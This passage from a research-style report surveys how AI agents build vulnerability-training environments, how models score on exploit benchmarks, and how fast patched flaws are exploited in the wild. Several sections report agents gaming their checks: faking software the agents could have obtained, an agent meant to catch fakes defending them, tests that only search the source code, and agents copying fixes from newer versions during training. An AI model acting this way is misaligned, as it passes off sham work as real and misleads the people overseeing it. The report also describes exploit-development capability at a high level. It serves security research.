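1. An agent reads the CVE record, follows its links and searches the web, then writes notes for the agents that come after it. It stops here if the software is proprietary or the source code is missing.
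2. Another agent writes the task as a bug report from an ordinary user, along with a reference fix and two tests. One test checks that the software's normal functions work. The other tries the attack and passes only if the attack fails.
3. A third agent installs the vulnerable software in a container. It cannot see the tests or the fix, which makes it harder to build a sham that merely satisfies them.
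4. A script runs both tests. The normal functions must work and the attack must succeed. If not, an agent repairs the environment or returns a faulty file to the agent that wrote it.
5. The script applies the reference fix and runs the tests again. The normal functions must still work, and the attack must now fail.
6. A last agent looks for faked software, leaked answers and tests that only search the source code for certain text. The script then repeats the checks from start to finish.

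Stages 4 and 5 together form a differential check. A script, not the agent, decides whether each stage has succeeded.

CVE-Factory averaged 48 minutes per CVE in a trial on 215 flaws from PatchEval, a set of repair tasks that security experts had built by hand. That is 6 to 30 times faster than the experts. Luo and colleagues report that 20 copies running in parallel finished all 215 in under five hours, although at 48 minutes each they would have needed more than eight.

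In the PatchEval trial, CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests 95% of the time. The experts' fixes worked in CVE-Factory's environments 96% of the time, after Luo and colleagues excluded cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter. In one library that makes text safe to use in commands, the experts fixed only the Unix code, while CVE-Factory found the same flaw in the Windows code and fixed both.

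Dividing the work into stages seems essential. Of 31 CVEs from CVE-Genie's collection, CVE-Factory rebuilt 90.3%, CVE-Genie rebuilt 48.4%, and Claude Code, working as a single agent, rebuilt none. Merging CVE-Factory's first three stages reduced its rate to 71.0%, and merging its last three reduced it to 58.1%. Newer models may explain part of CVE-Factory's lead over CVE-Genie, since it used Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while CVE-Genie used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

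### Faked software and the 66.2%

PatchEval covers only three programming languages, so Luo and colleagues also tried CVE-Factory on 554 CVEs published between May and December 2025. It reported 499 successes, but human checkers rejected 187 of them, leaving 312, or 56.3% of the 554.

In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had faked the software. The real software was unavailable for 42 of these, for example because its owner had deleted the code or charged for it. In the other 52, the agents could have obtained it. One agent noted that the program was too complex and decided to imitate it, and the agents after it accepted the decision. Even the agent responsible for finding fakes sometimes defended them. Another 51 rejected cases had tests that searched the source code without running an attack, and in 24 the environment revealed the fix.

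Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 66.2%, "excluding objectively irreproducible cases". They do not list the exclusions, but the figure matches 312 out of 471, which would leave out the 42 cases of unavailable software, six failures with outside causes such as network timeouts, and 35 cases in which their own script could not interpret the test results. The last group hardly counts as irreproducible. If only the unavailable software is excluded, the rate is 60.9%. The paper's introduction gives the sample as 454 CVEs, apparently by mistake, since the detailed counts add up to 554.

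None of these rates applies to CVEs in general. More than 7,000 new records appeared in December 2025 alone, and Luo and colleagues chose candidates that looked easy to rebuild. They scored CVEs, adding 30 points for a link to a public exploit or proof of concept and 15 for a link to a patch, and deducting 50 if the flaw was in firmware, so a flaw with public attack code was more likely to become a training environment.

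Luo and colleagues later built more than 1,000 further environments for training, and describe no human check of these. If CVE-Factory made mistakes at the rate implied by the rejections, more than a third of them were faulty. An automatic judge might solve this problem. Its first version wrongly accepted 16 of 70 cases because it gave weight to the agents' excuses. Luo and colleagues then instructed it to ignore the excuses and gave it a list of ten kinds of fault. In a later trial, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on all 500 CVEs.

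### Training a model to repair flaws

Luo and colleagues used the new environments to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to repair flaws. They recorded about 4,000 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.5 attempting the tasks, then trained Qwen3-32B, the weaker model, to imitate them, a method called distillation.

For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,000 trajectories from SETA, a set of 400 general command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench, in the last column, tests similar general tasks.

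| Model | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Trained on 4,000 SETA trajectories | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| Trained on 4,000 CVE trajectories | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the teacher | 41.3% | 32.1% | 48.8% |

General command-line trajectories alone added 16.4 of the 30.5 points in the rise from 5.3% to 35.8%, so more than half of the rise did not require vulnerability records. The untrained model took about 16 steps per task and submitted its fix without testing it. After training on the CVE trajectories, it took about 58 steps and ran tests. Training on many kinds of task could teach a model to work longer and check its results.

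Training in the CVE environments accounts for up to 14.1 points on LiveCVEBench and 9.0 on PatchEval. The LiveCVEBench figure may overstate their value, because CVE-Factory built both the test and the training tasks, with the same style of bug report. Some of the gain may also come from the CVE tasks being more varied than SETA's 400. On Terminal-Bench, the two trained models' scores differed by only one task, which suggests the extra benefit was specific to repairing flaws.

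This comparison does not separate the effect of the environments from that of the teacher. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they discarded Claude Opus 4.5's failed attempts, so the tests may not have been used to choose the examples. The student performed slightly worse than its teacher, and may have learned mainly from the teacher's way of working. To measure the value of the environments alone, researchers could repeat the training with a weaker teacher, or let the student practise in the environments by trial and error. Luo and colleagues did neither, and cite the high cost of keeping thousands of environments running for trial and error.

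That kind of practice is also harder to supervise, because a model learns whatever earns the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that some agents working on ordinary programming tasks installed a newer version of the software and copied the fix from it. Xiaomi's staff removed later code changes, cut off the network and had a separate agent search the environments for remaining leaks, repeating the cleanup until that agent found none. The models still found some shortcuts during training, in fewer than 2% of trajectories.

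### Training a model to trigger flaws

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on attack tasks like those in CyberGym. They built the environments from ARVO, other OSS-Fuzz flaws and ordinary CVE records. For the CVE records, they used the affected version numbers to find the change that fixed the flaw, then built the software as it was just before and just after that change. They discarded flaws that existing models could trigger directly.

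The teacher was GLM 5.2, one of the models in ReproBench. Yang and colleagues also gave it a written procedure, which they call a skill, for analysing flaws by inspecting the code, exploring possible inputs systematically, checking the evidence and changing approach if the check fails. They then trained the open model Qwen 3.5 only on trajectories that passed the success check. The resulting model, OpenAegis, runs without the written procedure.

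| Model | Time per attempt | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before training | 60 minutes | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2, the teacher, without the procedure | 60 minutes | 43.3% |
| GLM 5.2 with the procedure | 15 minutes | 46.5% |
| OpenAegis | 60 minutes | 58.1% |

OpenAegis did better than its teacher, which simple imitation does not easily explain. The differential check is a likely reason. If GLM 5.2 fails at a task four times and succeeds once, the check discards the failures and OpenAegis learns from the success, so its training examples are better than the teacher's average attempt. But OpenAegis also started from a different model and had four times as long per attempt as the teacher with the procedure, so the comparison does not show how much the check contributed.

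The written procedure influenced the student. It recommends systematic exploration, for which Qwen 3.5 made about one call in every 100 trajectories, while OpenAegis averaged 1.32 calls per trajectory. So human knowledge of how to analyse flaws contributed to the result, along with the environments and the teacher.

A more serious doubt is that OpenAegis may have seen solutions to some of its test tasks during training. CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz and ARVO, which also supplied much of the training data, and Yang and colleagues describe no step that removed CyberGym's flaws before training. Part of the 28.5-point gain may therefore come from memorized solutions.

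In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a small planner model on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested on 200 others. For each attempt, the planner writes a short strategy, such as where to look in the code and what kind of input to try. A separate model, which they did not train, carries out the strategy.

With GPT-5.5 as the acting model, the results on the 200 test tasks were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
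|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| Up to eight independent attempts | 63.0% |
| Repeated attempts that learn from earlier failures | 77.0% |
| The same, with the trained planner | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement came from retrying and learning from failures, which requires automatic feedback from the target but no training. The trained planner added 7.5 points, or 15 more tasks. Practice alone doesn't explain this gain, because Du and colleagues first trained the planner on examples from stronger commercial agents. They then rewarded it for strategies that made more progress when the acting model followed them.

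At this stage, the Xiaomi models practised on OSS-Fuzz flaws by trial and error, without a teacher's trajectories to imitate. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the differential check was a poor source of rewards because it had the same kinds of fault that Ding and Wu found in CyberGym. Wrong verdicts distort the score in a test, and when used as rewards they train the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Xiaomi's staff therefore rewarded an input only if it caused the right type of memory error in the right function, according to the sanitizer's crash report. They took the task description from the same report, so the instructions and the check always referred to the same flaw. This reward needs no patched version of the software, but it works only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect.

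### Walkthroughs, puzzles and simulated attacks

Practice machines built for people also became training material. For *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500 walkthroughs of machines on Hack The Box and VulnHub. They extracted each command and its result, then had a language model supply the reasoning that might have led the expert to run the command. This produced about 14,000 examples without rerunning the machines.

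Training had two stages. In the first, the model predicted the expert's next command and earned a reward according to how closely its prediction matched. In the second, it attempted capture-the-flag puzzles in a running environment. It earned 1 point for finding the flag and 0.1 for a command that worked, and lost 0.1 for one that failed.

The model, which can run on a single good graphics card, solved one of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks (3.0%) before training and eight (24.2%) after both stages, with three attempts per task. Either stage alone brought it to only three (9.1%). The walkthroughs and the practice seem to have complemented each other, though the counts are small. Ordinary imitation of the walkthroughs, without rewards for near matches, brought no improvement.

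Kong and colleagues trained their model mostly on solutions that people had published to help other players. The training needed only two high-end processors, compared with 64 for Luo and colleagues' model and 256 for OpenAegis.

Two other projects trained models to solve capture-the-flag puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an automatic system that assembled 658 puzzles in containers, taking minutes for each. Training on 486 successful trajectories from these puzzles raised scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three tests. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) had language models simulate attack sessions instead of using running environments. Training on the simulated sessions raised scores by up to 11.4 points.

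The two gains show that a model can improve considerably at these puzzles without real targets, probably by learning how a competent attacker proceeds. They do not show that simulation is better, because they are maximums from separate experiments. A simulated session cannot establish that an attack would work on real software, so training that depends on a reliable check still needs a real environment.

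### One environment for attack and defence

An environment for repair training already contains most of what attack training needs:

| Part | Use in repair training | Use in attack training |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable software | The agent changes it | The agent attacks it |
| Known attack | It must fail after the agent's change | It shows that the flaw can be triggered |
| Reference fix | It shows that a repair is possible | The agent's attack must fail once it is in place |
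| Tests of normal functions | They must still pass | They show that the target is working |

How easily a repair environment can be turned into an attack environment depends on the flaw. Memory errors need little change, because a sanitizer detects any input that triggers the error. For a flaw in a web application, CVE-Factory's test runs attacks chosen in advance, and an agent may find a different one, so someone would have to write a check for the damage itself, such as the missing dataset in Lunary. CVE-Genie's verifiers show that a language model can often write such a check.

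Adapting attack environments to repair tasks takes more work. CyberGym's environments can show whether an attack still succeeds after a change, but without tests of normal functions, an agent could pass by disabling the affected feature. Yang and colleagues used CVE-Factory's method to add repair tasks to their training data, but have not yet tested OpenAegis as rigorously on repair as on triggering flaws.

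Researchers have already used the same flaws for both repair and attack. PatchEval began as a test of repair, but *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes a system that wrote working proofs of concept for 54.3% of PatchEval's flaws from their CVE descriptions. Each CVE-Factory environment also includes an attack that works on the unpatched software, so Luo and colleagues left unpatched flaws out of their public release.

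It is unclear whether the skills transfer as readily as the environments. Luo and colleagues did not test their repair model on attacks. Repairing and attacking software both require a model to find the relevant code, run the software and learn from the result, so training for one probably helps somewhat with the other. However, a model repairing a flaw does not have to work out which input reaches it if the bug report already includes that input.

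A model can also learn only a limited amount from triggering flaws. From one generation of Xiaomi's larger model to the next, its score rose from 40.0% to 94.0% on CyberGym, but only from 0.2% to 17.8% on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit. The new environments cannot account for all of these gains, since security tasks made up only 4% of the trial-and-error training and much else changed between the generations. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym's environments by its own method, so the 94.0% is not comparable with other developers' scores. But the gap between the two tests is large, and even larger for Xiaomi's smaller model, which scored 95.1% on CyberGym and 6.0% on ExploitGym.

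## 2026: from public patches to working exploits

Xiaomi's model could trigger almost every flaw in CyberGym but exploit fewer than a fifth of those in ExploitGym, because ExploitGym's task starts after the flaw has been triggered. A crash only stops the program. To gain control, the attacker has to use the underlying memory error to do more. For example, a program that reads slightly past the end of a list may reveal a few bytes it should have kept private. The attacker may then be able to read memory of their choice, change it, and finally run their own code. Security researchers call these partial abilities primitives.

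Modern systems have defences against each of these steps. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at different addresses each time a program starts, so the attacker does not know where they are. A stack canary is a secret value next to sensitive data, and the program stops if an overflow has changed it. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so that an attacker who controls it does not also control the rest of the computer. Some flaws are impossible to exploit even when all of these defences are off, however skilled the attacker.

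In spring 2026, researchers released two tests that start from a known flaw and measure how far an agent gets towards control.

### ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and how Anthropic's models did on it. The agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for one flaw, and has 300 turns to write an exploit.

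The test divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. In the lower tiers, the agent must reach the flawed code and trigger the flaw. It must then gain exploit primitives inside V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, and then access memory outside the sandbox. In the top tier, it controls what the V8 process executes, which in a browser would be like taking over a tab.

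Programs score all 16 capabilities, with no human or language-model judge. For the lower tiers, they run a differential check against the patched V8. For the higher tiers, they repeat the exploit under several random memory layouts, so an agent cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once.

Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards gained any primitives inside the sandbox, and only Claude Mythos Preview regularly got out of it. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. One other model, using a proprietary agent program, did so with two flaws, and the rest did so with none.

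The 21 successes come from six attempts at each flaw. In three of the six, the model received extra prompts to keep going if it stopped early or to finish if it was running out of turns. Lee and Brumley also picked flaws known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, as Epoch AI points out, so the result is weak evidence about V8 flaws in general.

At least one of the flaws dates from 2023 and already had public exploits, which the model may have seen in training. Those exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote a new one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters to real attackers, who may get only one try at a target. Lee had once privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the author of a public exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

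### ExploitGym and its judge

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym, is much larger, with 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, the running program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. Most of the 520 came from CyberGym, but the researchers had to rebuild the programs without the sanitizers, which would have blocked any exploit.

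To succeed, an agent must submit a flag, a secret value that the environment generates afresh and stores where the agent has no permission to read it. An agent that submits the right value must have run code with privileges it should not have, but it may not have used the intended flaw, so a second language-model agent reads the trajectory to decide whether it did. On 58 trajectories labelled by human experts, one of two judges agreed with the experts every time and the other, Claude Code, agreed 56 times. In both of its errors, Claude Code accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

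In the main test, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, with the defences off. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and reran the attempts that had succeeded.

| Model | Flag captured by any route | Intended flaw exploited (of 898) | Still exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
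| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with Claude Code as the only judge. If the error rate in the expert sample holds, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have exploited other flaws, which does not affect the ranking.

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and all of those from the four weakest models. With defences on, the best agent could exploit one flaw in 20 on its first attempt, which is the closest figure to an attacker's success rate against an up-to-date system. A few of the exploits that got past the defences were against the hardest targets. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, more than Mythos Preview's 12, and eight of these exploits still worked with the kernel's defences on.

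A crash that looks harmless can still be exploitable, as one of GPT-5.4's successes shows. A fuzzer had found a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only an ordinary error message in the version people use. GPT-5.4 worked out what had caused the crash, found a different way to trigger it in the normal version and eventually ran its own code. It did this with the defences off and could not repeat it with them on.

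The first two columns differ because the agents captured some flags through a flaw other than the one in the task. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags this way, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes it abandoned the given flaw as hopeless and searched the program for another. An attacker would count these as successes, but the researchers do not, because they wanted to compare agents on the same flaws.

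The scores probably understate what is possible. The ExploitGym researchers told Epoch AI that they expect only 60% to 70% of the flaws to permit code execution. On that estimate, the 17% of all flaws that Mythos Preview exploited would be about 27% of the exploitable ones. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still finding new exploits after two, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped finding new ones within 30 minutes. Across all runs of all models, agents exploited 239 of the flaws.

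GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost $23 each on average, but an attacker also has to pay for the failures. The 898 attempts cost an average of $34.55 each, so each of the 120 working exploits cost about $260, which is still a small sum for one.

With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of flaws, because ExploitGym includes many that a fuzzer found and nobody has shown to be exploitable. ExploitBench also supplied the patch and allowed six attempts.

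Later results have not changed the order of difficulty much. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such tasks. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Xiaomi's 17.8% on ExploitGym roughly matches Mythos Preview's 17.5%, although the two companies may have used different time limits or judges.

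### Eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches

In both tests, the agent starts with a prepared description or a triggering input, but an attacker in the patch gap may have only the patch. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested Anthropic's models in roughly the attacker's position (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*).

They took 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The model worked in a container without internet access. It received:

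- the change to the code, without the test that Mozilla's developers had written to go with it
- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
- two copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after

The researchers withheld the text of the security advisory, the input the original finder had used to demonstrate the flaw, and everything else in Mozilla's private bug report.

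First the model had to write a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched copy but not the patched one, the same differential check as in CyberGym. With three attempts per patch, Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first successful proof of concept after about 12 minutes and its 13th within 40. It was also more reliable than Opus 4.8. When the researchers ran 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

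Next the model had to turn a proof of concept into an exploit that could read a random secret from a file outside the engine's reach. The exploit had to work on the old copy and fail on the new one. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other models none. These times assume an attacker works on all the patches at once and count only the fastest of three attempts at each step, so the total computing time was much longer.

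Firefox is a hard target for attackers because it updates itself. But it is open source, and its developers put each fix into the public code before they ship the release that contains it. For these 18 flaws, the median gap was 19 days. If Mythos Preview had started when Mozilla published the first fix it exploited, it would have had a working exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. During that time, no user could have installed the fix in an ordinary release. Mozilla now ships small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

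### Eight privilege escalations from 21 Windows patches

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so to see what an update changed, an attacker has to compare the compiled files from before and after it. This used to take specialists a long time. Xiao and colleagues gave the models both sets of files for 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026. They also provided the public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the source code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's advisory. All 21 flaws became public after the models' training data ended.

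Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain complete control of it, which is called privilege escalation. The model could test its attempts on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version. A separate program then rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating.

| Model | Kernel crashed | Full control gained |
|---|---|---|
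| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 |

The 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in model fees and all came within six hours. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. As a rough comparison, a human expert working for the RAND report's median of 22 days would cost about $8,800 at the $50 an hour Fang and colleagues assumed. Windows kernel specialists charge more, but the RAND exploits were mostly for unpublished flaws, so the developer had no patch to study.

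Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had put 14 of the 21 in its two lowest groups. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one in the lowest group. The ratings may have been right about human attackers, but an administrator who used them to decide which flaws could wait would now take a greater risk.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines it manages and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. An attacker who started on the day of the update would have had the exploits within hours.

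### What remains between an exploit and a break-in

Xiao and colleagues write that a month's patches can now become working exploits "in a single afternoon", for a few thousand dollars and with no specialised expertise. The experiments support the claims about cost and speed better than the claim about expertise, because experts at Anthropic prepared the virtual machines, the reconstructed source code and the scripts for running each attempt. A beginner would have to do this first, and agents were poor at building their own targets in the experiments with web applications and firmware. This obstacle is probably small for Firefox and Windows, since anybody can download old versions, but large for a router or a hospital device.

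The exploits would also not have been enough for an attack. SpiderMonkey ran without the rest of Firefox, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. A real attacker must also find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study covers. Anthropic ran its public models with their safeguards turned off. In ExploitGym, when the researchers switched OpenAI's standard filters back on and used the default prompt, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts.

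With samples of only 18 and 21 flaws, the true success rates could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. Even the low end would put defenders at risk, because an attacker needs only one exploit from a month's patches.

The contrast with the past is less sharp than the study suggests. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws, but the other nine took less than a month. Householder and colleagues found that public exploit code, when it appeared at all, came a median of two days after the CVE record, so attackers could sometimes copy an exploit within days. Mythos Preview may have increased the number of flaws that people can exploit quickly more than it has sped up the fastest attacks.

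### How much a hidden description would protect

The Firefox experiment is relevant to whether publishing vulnerability records is dangerous, because Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 flaws without ever seeing an advisory or a CVE description. If MITRE and NIST had kept their descriptions of these flaws secret, it would have made almost no difference to the model's results.

This differs from the results of Fang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 agent exploited 13 flaws with the CVE description and one without it, but their agent had no patch. A description and a patch both show where the flaw is and what kind of mistake caused it, so an attacker who has one has less need of the other. CVE-Genie's results fit this explanation, since it reproduced ten of 15 flaws without the patch and 11 without the advisory.

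Developers cannot hide a patch the way a database can hide a vulnerability's description. Open-source projects work in public, and a company like Microsoft has to send the corrected files to every customer, including any who mean harm. Developers can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, as Mozilla did, or leave out material that would help attackers, such as the test that accompanies a fix.

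A CVE record or an advisory that links to the fix is still useful to an attacker, because it identifies which code change repaired a flaw. In the Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues chose the 18 changes and told the model that each was a security fix, with a severity rating. Somebody watching Firefox's public code would see many changes and would have to guess which ones were security fixes. An attacker could instead have a model read every change, which would cost more, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much more. It is unclear whether the model needed an advisory on Windows, because it had Microsoft's advisory as well as the files.

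### Whether real attacks followed

If exploits have become so cheap, attackers should be using more of the newly patched flaws, and sooner. Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, looked for this in the data of Google's threat intelligence group from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, they counted 127 exploited flaws in the whole of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Per month, the figures come to:

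| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others, mostly n-days | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The third row is approximate because it comes from subtracting rounded averages, but n-days account for more than half of the growth. The Google researchers think attackers may find it easier to have language models study patches and published proofs of concept than to look for new zero-days. The counts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

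Google's best example of fast exploitation is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI research agent found the flaw, which became public in February 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Mythos Preview did not exist yet, so attackers did not need a model of that class to move fast.

Attacks began even faster in a later case. On 8 November, the security company VulnCheck assigned a batch of CVE numbers to flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours on vulnerable decoy copies that VulnCheck had placed in seven countries. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 network addresses, so there may have been few attackers. The timing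 suggests that some attackers watch for new CVE records and use them to pick targets, even if they then work from the patch.

Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show a similar pattern. Exploitation began within a week of disclosure in 71% of cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Such percentages count only flaws that attackers exploit, and they tend to be high for recent flaws because those first exploited months after disclosure are not yet counted.

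There is some direct evidence of attackers using AI for this work. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, the first such case. Google thought it might have stopped the attack in time. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found attackers running an AI framework that wrote exploits for patched flaws and launched them without human input. Five months earlier, Anthropic had measured the same step from public patch to working exploit in a laboratory.

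### A steady share of a growing total

The share of new flaws that attackers exploit looks more reassuring. It has stayed near 1.4%, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, even as the number of new flaws has grown. By VulnCheck's count, the numbering authorities recorded more than 100,000 from January to mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. In September, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

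The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the share stays steady. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, administrators have 700 dangerous ones to deal with out of 50,000, and 1,400 out of 100,000. An administrator can use the share to estimate how likely a given new flaw is to matter, but the workload and the damage depend on the number of exploited flaws.

It is unclear whether the number has really doubled. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, including those of CISA and VulnCheck. It counted 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026, or 84 a month, some of them for flaws from earlier years. At that rate there would be fewer than 900 by mid-November, not 1,400. VulnCheck's catalogue alone gained 884 entries in 2025, about 74 a month, so listings seem to have grown much more slowly than new records. Google's count rose by only two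 thirds.

The sources disagree partly because they monitor different things. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's new flaws, a sixth of the share VulnCheck reported. When Baines wrote, VulnCheck's decoys had recorded attacks on eight of the OpenEMR flaws, but CISA's catalogue listed none of them. The number of new records is no more reliable. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now assign CVE numbers, which raises the total even if software has not become less secure. For that reason, the site never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number of new records.

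Even before the strongest models arrived, attackers may have had more exploits than they wanted to use. VulnCheck (2026) tracked over 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 of the CVEs from 2025, though much of the AI-written code among them did not work. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of that year's CVEs. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise reports that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. An attacker who wants to target a widely used product that is reachable from the internet gains little from an exploit for an obscure one, even if it is easy to produce. So far, attackers have also used few of the flaws that researchers found with AI. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

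Recent shares look lower than they will eventually be, because it takes time for someone to attack a flaw, someone else to notice, and a catalogue to list it. Zero Day Clock dates each flaw by its first listing, not by the first attack. The delay matters more in 2026 than usual because so many of the year's flaws are new. Google's figures imply about 61,000 disclosures by the end of August, so nearly 40% of the 100,000 flaws disclosed by mid-November were less than 11 weeks old at that point. If flaws had been published at a constant pace all year, 24% would have been that new.

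Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, but that only half of these cases are visible while a flaw is less than 11 weeks old. At a constant pace of publication, the visible share in mid-November would be 2% × (0.76 + 0.24 / 2), or about 1.8%. With the surge, it would be 2% × (0.6 + 0.4 / 2), or 1.6%, even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. A true rise of about a tenth could therefore look like no change. Even if no attacks on the newest flaws had come to light, the surge could hide a rise of only about a quarter, not a doubling.

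## 2026: overloaded databases and invented records

The surge in new records was more than the National Vulnerability Database could handle. On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up trying to enrich all of them. Every CVE still appears in the database, but analysts now put three groups first, which *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) lists:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the US government uses
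- flaws in critical software, a category from a 2021 executive order that includes operating systems and web browsers

NIST labels all other new records "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and may return to them if resources allow. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

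NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Under this rule, if Red Hat had submitted its score of 8.1 with the vsftpd record, NIST would normally not have added a 9.8.

NIST gave the volume of submissions as the reason. Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that rate, it would have enriched about 37,000 by mid-November 2026, when VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new records that year.

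### How the backlog formed

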